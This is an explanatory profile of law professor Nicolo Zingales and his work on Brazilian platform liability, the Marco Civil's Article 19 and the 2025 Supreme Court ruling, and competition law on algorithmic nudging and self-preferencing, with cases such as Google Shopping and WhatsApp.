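# Nicolo Zingales on AI and platform regulation from Brazil

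## Zingales's career and the Brazilian laws he works on

Nicolo Zingales is Professor of Information Law and Regulation at FGV Direito Rio, the Rio de Janeiro law school of the Fundação Getulio Vargas (FGV), a private Brazilian university and research institution. He studies digital platforms, which are online services, such as social networks and marketplaces, that connect groups of users and set the rules for how they deal with one another. He mainly asks what platform companies owe their users, their competitors and the public. He approaches this question through contract law, liability for what users post, competition law, data protection and, more recently, the regulation of artificial intelligence. He writes much of this work with others, most often his FGV colleague Luca Belli, and a good part of it concerns Brazil.

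### Career

Zingales trained as a lawyer in Italy. *Nicolo Zingales*, a researcher profile at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro (UFRJ), lists a first law degree at Ferrara (2001–2005), a master's in law at Bologna (2005–2007) and a doctorate in international economic law at Bocconi University in Milan (2008–2013). His early publications dealt with European competition procedure. One from 2008 compared European and American leniency programmes, which reward cartel members for confessing, and one from 2010 examined the official who protects the right to be heard in EU competition cases. By 2013 he was writing about search engines and how competition policy and data protection might both apply to them.

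He spent 2012–13 as a research fellow at New York University and part of 2014 at the Graduate Institute in Geneva. WILMap's *Nicolo Zingales*, a contributor page in Stanford's database of intermediary liability laws, also lists traineeships at the European Commission and the European Court of Justice, a Google Policy Fellowship at the think tank Research ICT Africa, and an early research appointment at FGV in Rio, where he later settled.

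His first long teaching post was at Tilburg University in the Netherlands, where he was an assistant professor by 2014. He then became a lecturer in competition and information law at the University of Sussex, and in June 2019 he joined Leeds as an associate professor, according to MyData's *Nicolo Zingales*. FGV Direito Rio's *Nicolo Zingales* lists two years in the Netherlands and three in England, which would put the move to Sussex around 2016 or 2017. By December 2020 he had moved to FGV, where he led the e-commerce research group, according to a speaker's page for a conference that month (MyData's *Nicolo Zingales*, 2020).

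He still leads that group, known by its Portuguese initials, NEEC. Its research is fairly applied, and in 2025 it published an empirical study of data protection in e-commerce and a report on Brazilian lawsuits over standard-essential patents, which manufacturers must use to make products that meet a technical standard.

Zingales was interested in Brazilian law before he worked in Brazil. In 2015, while at Tilburg, he published an article on whether Brazil's approach to intermediary liability could serve as a blueprint for the world. Intermediary liability rules determine when an intermediary, meaning any company that carries, hosts or finds content made by others, is legally responsible for what its users post. Brazil had passed its framework law on the subject only in 2014.

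### Public roles

Zingales is a non-governmental adviser to CADE, Brazil's competition authority, in the International Competition Network, through which the world's competition authorities cooperate. He also consults for the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP). FGV Direito Rio lists both roles on a page that includes a 2026 publication, so they look current. The only evidence for the UNDP work, however, is a line in his profiles that gives no dates or subject.

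The Stanford CIS profile *Nicolo Zingales*, online in August 2026, also lists him as a director of CPDP LatAm, the Latin American edition of the Computers, Privacy and Data Protection conference, and of the BRICS+ Digital Competition Forum, a meeting of academics and competition officials from Brazil, Russia, India, China, South Africa and other emerging economies. Belli holds the same title at CPDP LatAm.

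CyberBRICS's *4th BRICS+ Digital Competition Forum* (2025), the programme of the meeting held in Rio on 27 and 28 November 2025, lists Zingales as giving introductory remarks alongside Belli and CADE's president, Gustavo Augusto Freitas de Lima. Officials from the Brazilian finance ministry and CADE took part in a session on the government's proposal for ex ante regulation, which imposes duties on a company without proof that it has already broken competition law. The next day, Zingales moderated a panel on how AI providers turn their users' data, content and labour into a competitive advantage.

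These ties matter when reading his competition work because he advises the authority that would apply the rules he writes about. He sees the authority up close, but the rules would also expand its powers.

Zingales first became known in internet policy through the Dynamic Coalition on Platform Responsibility (DCPR). He no longer co-chairs it, though older profiles still list him as co-chair.

### The Dynamic Coalition on Platform Responsibility

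The DCPR belongs to the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), a United Nations forum where governments, companies, campaigners, engineers and academics discuss internet policy. The IGF works year-round and holds an annual meeting. It makes no treaties or regulations. According to IGF's *About Us*, it informs people with policy-making power but produces no negotiated outcomes. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly made the forum permanent. In *WSIS+20 The UN Swallows the IGF* (2025), the Internet Governance Project regarded this as the only notable result of a three-day review.

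Dynamic coalitions are the IGF's volunteer working groups. The idea dates from the first IGF meeting, in Athens in 2006. IGF's *Dynamic Coalitions* defines them as open groups with members from different sectors, devoted to one or more internet governance issues. To start one, founders need only send the IGF Secretariat a written application with a reason for the group, an action plan, an open mailing list, a contact person and representatives of at least three stakeholder groups. After that, the coalition's main formal duty is to submit an annual report, though this is loosely enforced. According to IGF's *DCCG Virtual Meeting Summary Report* (2026), participants at a coordination meeting in January 2026 noted that some coalitions had sent nothing for years and might be dormant.

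Belli, Zingales and Primavera De Filippi, a researcher at the French research agency CNRS, founded the DCPR in 2014. They set out their reasons in *A New Dynamic Coalition on Platform Responsibility within the IGF*, published by MediaLaws. A platform's terms of service, the standard contract that users must accept to use it, work rather like a country's law because they decide what people may say and do on the platform. But the company alone writes them and can change them. They apply across borders, few users can read them to the end, and the constitutional guarantees that would restrain a state do not apply when a company removes a post under them.

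The founders proposed a remedy that was itself contractual. The coalition would draft model clauses, called Platform-User Protections, starting with clauses on content removal. Companies could copy these into their terms of service and display a simple label to show that they had done so, much as authors use Creative Commons labels to show how others may reuse their work. Users would recognise the label and favour the companies that carried it, and this demand would encourage other companies to adopt the clauses.

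The last step is the weak one because it assumes that dissatisfied users can go elsewhere. Users of a large social network may have no alternative, and a better-drafted contract would not give them one. The scheme also needed companies to volunteer. The founding list of interested stakeholders included employees of Google and Facebook, along with the Electronic Frontier Foundation and other campaign groups, but expressing interest did not commit anyone to adopting a clause.

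Zingales opened the coalition's first meeting, in Istanbul on 4 September 2014. *Report of the "inception" meeting at the 2014 IGF* (Zingales and Belli, 2014) shows how the agenda widened. Participants wanted users to have a hearing and an effective remedy before an impartial decision-maker, and a say when the terms changed. They also insisted that any framework distinguish between platforms by size and function, and between kinds of user, such as adults and children. They agreed to produce first recommendations to platforms on human rights due diligence, then the model clauses.

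Belli, De Filippi and Zingales wrote the recommendations, which the coalition presented at the IGF's 2015 meeting as *Recommendations on Terms of Service and Human Rights*. They then became an annex to a study co-sponsored by FGV and the Council of Europe, the Strasbourg human rights organisation, and to *Platform Regulations* (2017), which Belli and Zingales edited. In 2019 the coalition added best practices on users' right to an effective remedy. The Dynamic Coalition on Platform Responsibility's *Annual Report (2022)* does not list the labels among the coalition's outputs.

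None of these texts is legally binding, and courts are free to cite them or not. Any effect they have comes from other institutions borrowing from them. The coalition says many elements of its recommendations appear in the Council of Europe's 2018 recommendation to its member states on the roles and responsibilities of internet intermediaries. This is the coalition's own view of its influence, though the jointly sponsored study makes it plausible. The 2018 recommendation is not binding either, and Brazil is not a member of the Council of Europe.

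Zingales helped to coordinate the group for about eight years. According to Digital Watch's *Dynamic coalition on platform responsibility* (2019), he opened its session at the 2019 IGF by separating platform responsibility into economic value and social values such as democracy, human rights and the protection of labour. Yasmin Curzi replaced him as co-coordinator in 2022. The group is still active, and the Dynamic Coalition on Platform Responsibility's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes a policy brief on "nudify" apps and AI-generated intimate images in Brazil, as well as plans to study automated content moderation. The report does not link Zingales personally to this newer work.

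### Luca Belli and the Glossary

Belli was a doctoral student in Paris when he and Zingales started the coalition. He is now Professor of Digital Governance and Regulation at FGV. According to Tech Policy Press' *Luca Belli*, he directs the Center for Technology and Society there, as well as CyberBRICS, a project on digital policy in the BRICS countries. He also sits on the Brazilian presidency's cybersecurity committee.

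Zingales has written only part of his work with Belli. Their joint papers, often with further co-authors, cover platform responsibility, intermediary liability under Brazilian law, facial recognition and data protection in Latin America. He has written most of his competition work without Belli, either alone or with other co-authors. He worked with Bruno Renzetti on mergers and with Arthur Sadami on sports broadcasting and patents. He usually writes with E. Bakonyi on nudging, which means steering people's choices through the way options are presented, without forbidding any of them. A position in a joint paper therefore belongs to everyone who signed it, and it would be a mistake to treat "Belli and Zingales" as a single author with a single theory.

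Belli, Curzi and Zingales edited the *Glossary of Platform Law and Policy Terms*, which the DCPR launched in 2021 and then turned into a wiki open to anyone. The coalition presents it as one of its collaborative efforts to give policymakers material they can use, but it has no more legal force than the coalition's other texts.

Definitions matter to lawyers because they determine who has to obey a law. An internet access provider is an intermediary because it carries other people's content, but it is not a platform in the sense used above because it does not set the rules for how its customers deal with one another. A social network is both. A law that imposes a duty on "intermediaries" therefore applies to both companies, but one that imposes it on "platforms" applies only to the social network. If two countries use the same word for different groups of companies, their officials can agree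 on a principle and still regulate different companies.

Competition authorities have run into the same difficulty. Zingales once presented to his BRICS counterparts a report on digital markets that CADE had prepared with the other countries' authorities. According to HSE, the Moscow university, the report's central point was that regulators had to agree on the meaning of basic terms such as "digital platform", "aggregator" and "digital ecosystem". Agreeing on terms is a modest aim that leaves open what the duties should be.

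### The Brazilian laws, the bills and CADE

The **Marco Civil**, passed in 2014 and in force, is Brazil's framework law for the internet. It sets out the rights of internet users and the duties of the companies that connect them or run online services. Article 19 governs liability for users' content, but the Supreme Court held it partly unconstitutional in June 2025, so its text alone no longer gives the full rule.

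The **LGPD**, Brazil's general data protection law, was passed by Congress in 2018, and most of it took effect in 2020. It governs how companies and public bodies collect, use and share information about identifiable people, so it covers any AI system that processes such information.

**CADE**, the Administrative Council for Economic Defence, is Brazil's competition authority. It reviews mergers and punishes anticompetitive conduct in every sector of the economy. Its general superintendence investigates, and its administrative tribunal makes the final decision.

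The **AI bill**, PL 2338/2023, would set general rules for developing and using artificial intelligence in Brazil. The Senate passed a version in December 2024, and the bill has been with the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, since then. In June 2026 the Chamber's president said that deputies were still drafting their text and that progress depended on talks with the Senate, as Lins reported in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (2026). A month later the vote had been postponed until after the 2026 elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026).

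The **digital markets bill**, PL 4675/2025, is not law either. The federal government proposed it, and it would let CADE impose special duties on the largest digital companies, with a new superintendence to prepare the cases. The Chamber approved it on 3 December 2026, and it now goes to the Senate (Câmara dos Deputados, *Câmara conclui votação do projeto que regulamenta concorrência de mercados digitais*). On 16 November, shortly before the vote, Zingales and Sadami (2026) set out to demystify the bill for readers of the legal news site JOTA in *Desmistificando o PL dos mercados digitais*. JOTA summarised the bill's purpose as lowering barriers to entry and limiting the power of large digital intermediaries.

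## Platforms as rule-makers and their liability for what users post

In *Platform Regulations*, Belli and Zingales (2017) collected research on how platforms make and enforce rules for their users and how states regulate the platforms. In the chapter *Law of the land or law of the platform?*, Belli, Francisco and Zingales (2017) argue that platforms increasingly do regulatory and police work that traditionally belongs to public law. Public authorities delegate some of this work to the companies, and the companies take on the rest to avoid liability.

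In *Plataformas no Marco Civil da Internet* (Dias, Belli and colleagues, 2023), Zingales and four FGV colleagues later compared this power to the three branches of a state. They explain that a platform has an almost legislative power because it writes the terms of service, and an almost executive power because its software applies those terms and decides which posts people see. It also acts almost as a judge when it resolves disputes under its own terms.

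The 2017 argument creates a difficulty for this later work. If companies police their users to avoid liability, making them liable for more content will probably make them police more. Zingales and his co-authors had to deal with this difficulty in 2023, when they proposed stricter liability for the largest platforms.

### What fifty contracts allowed

*Terms of Service and Human Rights* (Venturini, Louzada and colleagues, 2016), the study that FGV produced with the Council of Europe's support, tested how platforms used their contractual power. It examined the contracts of 50 platforms against three rights: freedom of expression, privacy and due process. Zingales and his five co-authors turned these rights into 32 questions, drawing on the Council of Europe's guide for internet users and on United Nations and Inter-American human rights reports. A team at FGV and two law students at Tilburg,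 whom Zingales coordinated, then answered the questions separately for each platform.

| Clause in the terms of service | Share of the 50 platforms | Agreement between coders |
|---|---|---|
| May monitor or remove content for vague reasons | 46% | 68% |
| Promises notice and a hearing before removing content after a complaint | 4% | 74% |
| Promises notice and a chance to object before closing an account | 0% | 88% |
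| Lets third parties track users | 80% | 83% |
| Promises to give authorities user data only after a specific legal process | 10% | 76% |
| Promises notice of any change to the terms | 30% | 63% |
| Requires arbitration | 34% | 95% |
| Fixes where users must sue | 86% | 83% |

On due process, none of the platforms studied promised to hear users before closing their accounts, and 88% expressly reserved the right to close accounts without notice. Some clauses also conflicted with Brazilian law. The Marco Civil voids clauses that deny users the option of a Brazilian court for disputes over services provided in Brazil, yet Facebook's terms required all disputes to be heard in California.

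The figures describe contracts, and a company may notify users without having promised to, so the 4% figure probably understates how often users received a hearing. Under the coding rules, if one coder found a relevant clause and the other two found nothing, the single finding stood. If all three gave different answers, the platform counted as contradictory, so that category includes both badly drafted contracts and disagreements between coders. The agreement scores are also weaker evidence of reliability than they appear, because a question would score 50% if only two of the three coders agreed on every platform. The lowest score, 63%, was for whether a platform had to announce changes to its terms. Three legally trained teams often disagreed on that, so ordinary users would probably struggle as well.

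Venturini and colleagues left out paid services and mobile apps, and they finished in March 2016. Their percentages describe contracts from that period and are weak evidence about today's contracts.

### From notice to appeal

The Dynamic Coalition on Platform Responsibility addressed the due process problem in its *Best Practices on Platforms’ Implementation of the Right to an Effective Remedy* (2019), which Belli and Zingales coordinated. The document starts from Article 2.3 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which requires states to give people a remedy when someone violates their rights. The coalition applied this duty to companies, which the treaty does not bind directly.

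Citing the best practices, Dias and colleagues argue that every provider should offer a complaints channel, handle complaints with at least minimal diligence, and give users enough information, in time, to exercise their rights. Digital Watch's *Platform responsibility* reports that Marta Cantero of the University of Helsinki, speaking at a DCPR session, said a platform should respond to a removal request only after an internal human review. She also said that both parties should participate meaningfully, under basic rules of due process, and that the platform should carry out the result.

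Venturini and colleagues counted a platform's own dispute procedure as good practice only if users could still go to court. Otherwise they treated it as a barrier to justice.

The human review is the expensive part. A large platform receives far more complaints than its staff can study closely, and victims of harassment want an answer within hours. A smaller company could spend much of its budget on human review alone, which is a good reason to vary the duty with a platform's size.

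### Liability in Africa, anonymity and the Brazilian model

Zingales came to liability for user content through comparative work. He wrote a 2013 report on best practices in intermediary liability for Africa and a 2020 chapter on the same subject, *Intermediary Liability in Africa: Looking Back, Moving Forward?*, for an Oxford handbook. He also consulted on internet freedom for two groups active in the region, the Association for Progressive Communications and CIPESA. South Africa's 2002 electronic communications act offers a contrast with Brazilian law, since it uses takedown notices and protects providers only if they belong to a recognised industry body and follow its code of conduct.

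His 2014 article, *Virtues and Perils of Anonymity*, grew out of *Delfi v. Estonia*. Delfi, an Estonian news site, let readers comment without registering. About six weeks after a set of abusive comments appeared, the victim's lawyers complained. Delfi removed the comments that day, but the Estonian courts still held it liable. In 2013 the European Court of Human Rights found no violation of free expression, partly because the victim could hardly sue authors whom nobody could identify. The court's Grand Chamber upheld the result in 2015.

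Zingales used the case to examine how liability law should balance a right to anonymity against the harm anonymous speakers can do. If a site is liable for comments by people it cannot identify, its cheapest response is to require names or close the comments section. Whistleblowers and abuse victims would then lose their anonymity along with abusers. Platforms had no settled practice on anonymity. Venturini and colleagues found that 28% of the platforms they studied allowed anonymity or pseudonyms and 32% did not.

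The Marco Civil gave intermediaries much more protection than *Delfi* did. Zingales considered it as a global blueprint in 2015, and part of its appeal was the way Brazil made it. The Ministry of Justice drafted the first version with FGV's Center for Technology and Society, and the public could debate and comment on the text online between 2009 and 2014. Zingales's article also traces the bill's amendments, some of which came from lobbying by the cultural industries, prosecutors and campaign groups. Another country could copy the consultation, but the law's exceptions came out of Brazilian politics. Its central rule also depends on courts that ordinary people can afford to use, which many countries lack.

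### Article 19 and the court order

Before 2014, Brazilian judges disagreed about who was liable for unlawful posts. Dias and colleagues recount that some held only the user liable, while others held the company strictly liable, either because its business was inherently risky or because the unlawful post was a defect in a consumer service. A third group held the company liable only if it was at fault, which for some judges meant ignoring a victim's complaint and for others meant ignoring a court order.

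Congress chose the last option. Under Article 19, an intermediary that hosted users' content was liable only if it failed to do what it technically could to obey a specific court order to remove that content. Strictly speaking, it was liable for disobeying the order rather than for the post. It could still remove posts voluntarily under its terms of service.

Congress made two exceptions to the court-order rule. Platforms had to remove intimate images published without consent once the victim notified them, and the rule did not cover copyright. To make going to court easier, the law let victims use small claims courts, where they can start a case without a lawyer, and let judges order early removal.

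In April 2023 ABCID, an association of Brazilian digital inclusion centres, told the Supreme Court that this was still too heavy a burden. Zingales signed its brief with the same four FGV colleagues. They cited research in which small claims cases took nine months on average at first instance and up to twelve more on appeal. A victim who did not get an early order could therefore wait 21 months. The figures come from the federal small claims courts, which mainly hear claims against federal bodies, so they are only a rough guide to suits against platforms. Delay is still a real problem, because a post can do most of its damage in its first few days.

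### Liability that rises with risk

Dias, Belli, Zingales, Gaspar and Curzi do not want to abolish Article 19, which they consider suitable for the companies Congress had in mind, namely small and medium-sized platforms that do not make their money by profiling users. They want a platform's duties to rise with, at a minimum, its size and the risk created by its moderation and recommendation systems. FGV Direito Rio lists a 2026 chapter by the same five authors, with an equivalent English title, in the *Routledge Handbook of Social Media, Law and Society*.

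They judge that risk with three criteria from financial regulation, where the failure of one large bank can damage the whole economy. The first is the number of users, because content spreads quickly and unpredictably through a large audience. The second is how closely the service connects different actors, because coordinated groups can exploit those connections. The third is dependence, or how easily users could switch to something else. Many Brazilian mobile plans don't count certain social networks against the customer's data allowance, which makes those networks hard to replace for people on low incomes.

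The business model also matters. A platform that shows posts from accounts a user follows does less to determine what that user sees than one that ranks posts by predicted engagement. Dias and colleagues argue that the second kind remains a mere intermediary only if users know what the recommendation system is designed to achieve and can effectively control how it profiles them. Without that control, they say, the platform becomes a co-author and should lose its Article 19 protection. In support, they cite Article 3 of the same law, the Marco Civil, which makes companies responsible according to their activities.

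The duties increase with a provider's risk. Every provider that wants Article 19's protection must run a complaints channel and handle complaints diligently. Riskier providers would also have to offer fast human review of takedown decisions and publish regular transparency reports. The riskiest would, in addition, have to give users control over recommendations and submit their algorithms to independent audits.

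The five authors do not say how many users or how much risk would move a company up to the next step of duties. ABCID's brief argues that a threshold is a political choice that parliament should make, as Germany's did when it applied its 2017 social media law only to networks with more than two million registered users there. This is sensible, but until parliament sets a threshold, judges would find the proposal hard to apply, and a company with a million users could not tell from it which duties it had.

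### The over-removal objection

The main argument for the court-order rule is that without it, platforms would have an incentive to delete lawful posts. A platform earns almost nothing from any single post but may owe damages if it leaves an unlawful one online. If a complaint is enough to create liability, deleting the post is the safe choice even when the complaint is false, so a politician could remove criticism by sending a letter.

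ABCID's brief answers this objection partly by disputing the evidence for it. It cites the American law professors Leslie Kendrick and Mary Anne Franks, who find that courts have usually assumed this kind of "chilling effect" without demonstrating it. The brief adds that weak moderation also silences people. In Norwegian surveys, Marjan Nadim and Audun Fladmoe found that women who had been attacked online were more likely to stop expressing opinions there. Dias and colleagues also cite Jonathon Penney's survey of American internet users, in which laws against online abuse made women more willing to post.

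This is good evidence that unmoderated abuse harms free speech, but it is weaker as an answer to over-removal. Kendrick defines the chilling effect in terms of speakers who stay silent because they fear the law. The worry about platforms is that a company that fears the law will delete someone else's speech, and surveys of speakers cannot show how often that would happen. The five authors themselves cite studies that found a substantial risk of over-blocking by automated tools, which have trouble with context.

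Dias and colleagues' other reply is stronger. The objection leaves out the options between deleting a post and doing nothing. They reproduce a list by the law professor Eric Goldman of several dozen such options, including adding a warning, turning off comments, stopping recommendations and withholding advertising income. If the law accepted one of these as a diligent response, a cautious company would have less reason to delete doubtful posts. But a company that cannot predict whether judges will accept the lesser measure may still delete to be safe.

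The brief also addresses the privatisation problem from 2017. ABCID accepts that the state may not hand the balancing of fundamental rights entirely to companies. It defends a mixed system in which only large platforms make the first decision, under transparency rules set by the legislature, and public bodies can review the result. Zingales and his co-authors thus retain the earlier warning by making private policing conditional on public review. This brings back the cost and delay of going to court, now for the person whose post the platform removed.

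### The June 2025 ruling

The Supreme Court decided two cases together on 26 June 2025. One concerned a fake Facebook profile, and the other concerned a group whose members insulted a teacher on Orkut, a social network that Google later closed. By eight votes to three, the court held that Article 19 did not sufficiently protect fundamental rights and was partly unconstitutional. It set out new rules to apply until Congress passes a law.

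A platform is now generally liable if it fails to remove criminal or otherwise unlawful content after a notice, as was already the case for intimate images. For crimes against honour, such as defamation, the court kept Article 19's rule that a platform is liable only if it disobeys a court order, though platforms may remove such posts after a notice. Once a judge has found a post offensive, social networks must remove identical copies after a notice, without a new court order. Article 19 also still applies to email, private messaging and closed video meetings.

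The court presumes that the platform is liable for paid adverts, boosted posts and networks of bots, even without a notice. The platform can avoid liability by proving that it acted diligently and within a reasonable time to take the content down.

A duty of care covers a closed list of grave content, including terrorism, incitement to suicide, child sexual abuse, human trafficking and attacks on democracy. Under this duty, a platform is liable for systemic failure, meaning it lacked adequate measures to prevent or remove such content. A single post is not enough to establish systemic failure, but the notice rule still applies to it. The court ruled out strict liability. It also required platforms to run complaints channels, follow due process, publish annual transparency reports and keep a legal representative in Brazil. The new rules do not apply retroactively.

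Much of this resembles what Zingales and his co-authors had asked for, especially the focus on systemic failure and the procedural duties. The court heard from many other parties, so the resemblance does not show that their brief persuaded it. The court also departed from the brief by basing duties mainly on the type of content and service, with no threshold for size, so a small forum and a global network face the same notice rule. ABCID had also criticised a proposal by the jurist Anderson Schreiber to extend the notice rule to all violations of personality rights, partly because it let platforms only remove content or do nothing. The court made notice the general rule anyway, but excluded crimes against honour, where false complaints are perhaps the greatest danger to political speech.

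The court published its full judgment in November 2025. Congress had also passed a law on children's online safety, signed that September. It requires platforms to remove content that violates children's rights when the victim or certain public bodies notify them, without a court order. Legal scholars have turned to what a duty of care requires, the subject of *Platform Duty of Care after the Supreme Court Ruling* (2025). The University of Sussex's *Dever de cuidado e plataformas de internet no Brasil* traces the term's earlier use in Brazil through civil, environmental, consumer and data protection law, among other fields. Judges can draw on many precedents from these fields, but duties developed for polluters or company directors don't specify how quickly a platform must find a terrorist video.

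### A paid advert for a fake investment

Suppose a fraudster pays a large social network to show an advert in which a famous presenter appears to recommend an investment fund that does not exist. A retired teacher sees the advert, transfers her savings and never gets them back.

Under the text of Article 19, the network owed her nothing unless it had already disobeyed a court order to remove that advert. She would probably have learned of the fraud only after paying, so an order would have come too late to help her. The fraudster was still liable, but she would have had to find him. She could argue that an advert the network sold was more than a user's content, but the article made no express exception for advertising.

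The 2025 ruling puts her in a much better position. Because the network sold the advert, the court presumes it is liable, and she does not have to show that anyone had complained. The network must prove that it acted diligently and in reasonable time. It might cite checks on the advertiser's identity and a quick removal. If it had ignored earlier reports about the same fraudster, it would probably lose.

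The 2023 proposal leads to a similar result for different reasons. ABCID argued that sponsored content calls for more diligence than ordinary posts, and that a provider should lose Article 19's protection if it actively helps organise unlawful content, which includes making money from it. Here the network made money from the content. Its size and its system for targeting adverts would raise the standard further. Losing the protection does not settle the case, however, because the brief does not specify who must prove whether the network was diligent. That could decide the teacher's claim, since only the network knows what checks it ran.

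The two approaches could lead to different results if a small local forum had sold the advert. The court's presumption would also apply to the forum, although a judge might expect fewer checks from it. The brief calls for diligence in proportion to a provider's size, which favours the forum, but it also removes the protection from any provider that profits from unlawful content. It does not specify which principle should prevail.

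## Competition law for digital platforms

The Supreme Court's liability rules apply to small forums and global networks alike, but competition law forbids abuse only by companies with market power. An authority must therefore first show that a platform has that power. Zingales has written mainly about the European version of this rule, Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which prohibits the abuse of a dominant position. CADE enforces a similar ban in Brazil.

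### Defining the market for a free service

Whether a company is dominant depends on which products compete with its own. Authorities usually start with a narrow group of products, imagine that one company sells them all, and ask whether it could profitably raise the price by about 5%. Suppose this company sells music streaming at R$20 a month and makes R$8 on each subscriber. At R$21 it would make R$9, so the increase is profitable unless more than about 11% of subscribers leave. If more would leave, the products they would switch to belong in the market too, and the authority repeats the test with the larger group.

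The SSNIP test fails for a free search engine or social network because a 5% increase on a price of zero is still zero, which gives users no reason to leave. In *The SSNIP Test and Zero-Pricing Strategies*, Mandrescu argues that the test needs an overhaul for such services. Some companies have argued that a free service has no market. An American court accepted this argument from Google in *Kinderstart*, while a Chinese court rejected it from the search engine Baidu.

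*Stretching EU competition law tools for search engines and social networks* (Graef, 2015) cites a 2013 work by Zingales for the point that people who are shopping may welcome relevant adverts, while others may see them as something they put up with to use the service for free. If users are putting up with adverts, an authority can ask whether they would leave if the platform showed more of them or let its results get worse. But a 5% increase in advertising is hard to define, and the same increase might annoy one user and help another. Zingales also published a chapter, *Product Market Definition in Online Search and Advertising*, in 2019, according to FGV Direito Rio.

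Advertisers pay money, so the ordinary test can work on their side of the platform. Graef warns that an authority must still consider both sides together, because advertisers fund the service that attracts users.

Even with a workable test, authorities can draw the market too narrowly. Hovenkamp (2025), in *Antitrust and eMarkets*, criticises a remark by the US Supreme Court that a platform serving two groups of customers competes for transactions only with other two-sided platforms. Amazon has about 40% of American e-commerce but 4% of all commerce, so how the market is defined could decide a case. Hovenkamp would treat online markets like any others and measure which substitutes buyers have for a particular product, online or offline.

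### When a nudge becomes an abuse

Dominance is lawful, so the authority must also prove abuse. On platforms, the suspected abuse is often a nudge. For example, many people whose phone comes with one browser installed will never download another, although they are free to. Zingales (2021) wrote in *Response to CMA Consultation on competition, algorithms and consumer harm*, addressed to the UK's competition authority, that a dominant company can use known consumer biases to get the effects of tying two products together without meeting the legal definition of tying. He disclosed in the same letter that he ran a UK consultancy advising clients on competition and platform regulation.

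His main precedent is the European Commission's case against Microsoft, which shipped Windows with its own media player. Users could install a rival player but could not remove Microsoft's. The Commission feared that developers and content providers would favour the player everyone already had, until no rival could catch up.

Zingales proposed that acceptable nudges should be transparent, be easy to opt out of, and increase the welfare of consumers in the market as a whole. He left open how much weight each criterion deserves in competition law, which matters when the criteria conflict. If a hidden default saves most people time, for example, an authority would have to choose between their convenience and their control over the decision.

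### What intent can prove

Zingales (2019), in *Antitrust intent in an age of algorithmic nudging*, examines how an authority can prove that algorithmic nudging was unlawful. He distinguishes subjective from objective intent. Subjective intent is what the company's people had in mind, as shown by evidence such as an internal email. A court infers objective intent from what a reasonable company would have meant by the same conduct, such as setting a price that makes sense only if a rival goes out of business.

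In *AKZO* (1991), the chemicals company AKZO offered low prices to customers of a smaller rival, ECS. The EU's Court of Justice presumed abuse if a price was below average variable cost, roughly the extra cost of making each unit. For prices between that level and average total cost, it required proof of a plan to eliminate the rival. Part of the proof was an internal document showing that AKZO had undercut ECS by much more than it needed to win an order.

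In *AKZO*, evidence of intent determined whether an ambiguous price was predatory. Intent mattered less in *Tetra Pak II* (1994), where it only supported a case already largely established by the prices. Tetra Pak charged 20 to 50% less for cartons in Italy than in other member states, and its Italian board had reported the need for major financial sacrifices to fight competition.

In *AstraZeneca* (2010), the EU's General Court went further and did not require proof of bad faith. The drug company had given patent offices misleading information to obtain longer protection for a medicine. The court reasoned that a dominant company had a special responsibility to be transparent and at least to correct its errors. Zingales reads this as a duty of care. Under such a duty, a company could be at fault for an algorithm's effect that it should have prevented, even if nobody planned it.

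Critics of intent evidence, including the American judge Richard Posner, reply that every company wants to beat its rivals. Staff boast about crushing competitors even when they are doing nothing wrong, and well-advised companies learn to keep such talk out of their emails. These critics think an authority should look at how the conduct affects the market.

Zingales accepts much of this. He criticises the *Compagnie Maritime Belge* judgment of 1996, in which a group of shipping lines had used "fighting ships" to match a rival's prices. The court found an abuse although the rival's market share had grown, on the ground that a failed attempt to remove a competitor was still an abuse. Under his own "qualified intent" test, an authority would have to show that the anticompetitive result was:

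- foreseeable, because the company knew of it or recklessly disregarded it;
- immediate, because it did not depend on competitors or consumers departing from their usual behaviour;
- substantial, because the evidence as a whole made it more likely than not.

The first condition depends on what the platform actually knows, which may be far more than a reasonable company would know. But it replaces negligence with recklessness, so a platform that was only careless might escape liability. The third condition is demanding too, since European courts had required only that conduct be capable of restricting competition. The company also holds most of the evidence. Zingales later suggested that companies disclose their datasets confidentially, so that authorities could rerun the design process and see whether the company could have predicted the effect.

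### The Google Shopping case

The Commission's 2017 decision against Google was his test case. The Commission found that Google gave its own comparison shopping service better placement in search results than rival services and exempted it from algorithms that demoted those rivals. A Google engineering director had warned in internal documents that Froogle, the earlier version of the service, would need a lot of "special treatment" to rank well.

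Zingales considers this convincing proof of a general plan to favour Google's service. But he objects that the Commission never specified which design choices breached a duty of care, or how much difference in treatment was too much. A company could therefore be liable for almost any result of its algorithm that favoured its own services, including one it could not have foreseen. This is a fair criticism of the decision's wording, but it fits the facts less well, because a company that exempts its own service from a demotion can foresee the result.

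Zingales proposed a safe harbour modelled on the notice-and-takedown rules for user content. A platform would escape antitrust liability for its algorithm's results if it tested the algorithm for bias and reduced any it found, answered complaints from businesses with an explanation, and accepted an independent body's decision on disputes. Complainants had waited from November 2009 to June 2017 for the Google decision, so a faster forum would be useful. The independent body would still have to decide what fair ranking means, a question he says the Commission left open.

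The EU's General Court upheld the decision in 2021, and the Court of Justice did so in 2024. The Court of Justice added that a dominant company does not break the law merely by treating its own products better than its rivals', and that whether it does depends on the circumstances. This provides part of the limit Zingales wanted, but not the precise standard. Zingales also sent his article to the Brazilian Senate's commission of jurists on AI regulation in June 2022 (Zingales, 2022).

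### WhatsApp under three laws

A single nudge can break several laws. In August 2016 WhatsApp told its users that it was updating its terms to reflect new features such as calls, and showed them a large button marked "accept". The new terms also let WhatsApp share account data with Facebook, which had bought it in 2014. Users could refuse the sharing, but the main screen did not show this option. According to the Italian authority, AGCM, users would find it only if they followed the link to read the terms, and the box was already ticked in favour of sharing.

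AGCM enforces both competition and consumer law, and on 11 May 2017 it issued two decisions against WhatsApp under consumer law. The first held that WhatsApp had obtained consent through an unfair and aggressive practice and fined it €3 million. The second, AGCM (2017), found specific clauses in WhatsApp's contract unfair. ICPEN's *AGCM investigates WhatsApp for unfair service terms*, a summary from when the proceedings opened, describes the clauses under investigation, which included the choice of Californian law, WhatsApp's power to change the terms without giving reasons, and broad exclusions of its liability.

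Zingales (2017), in *Between a rock and two hard places*, called the first decision sensible and well reasoned. WhatsApp had argued that sending data to Facebook was not a commercial practice. AGCM answered that users could be giving their data in exchange for the service, and that WhatsApp itself had linked the sharing to better advertising.

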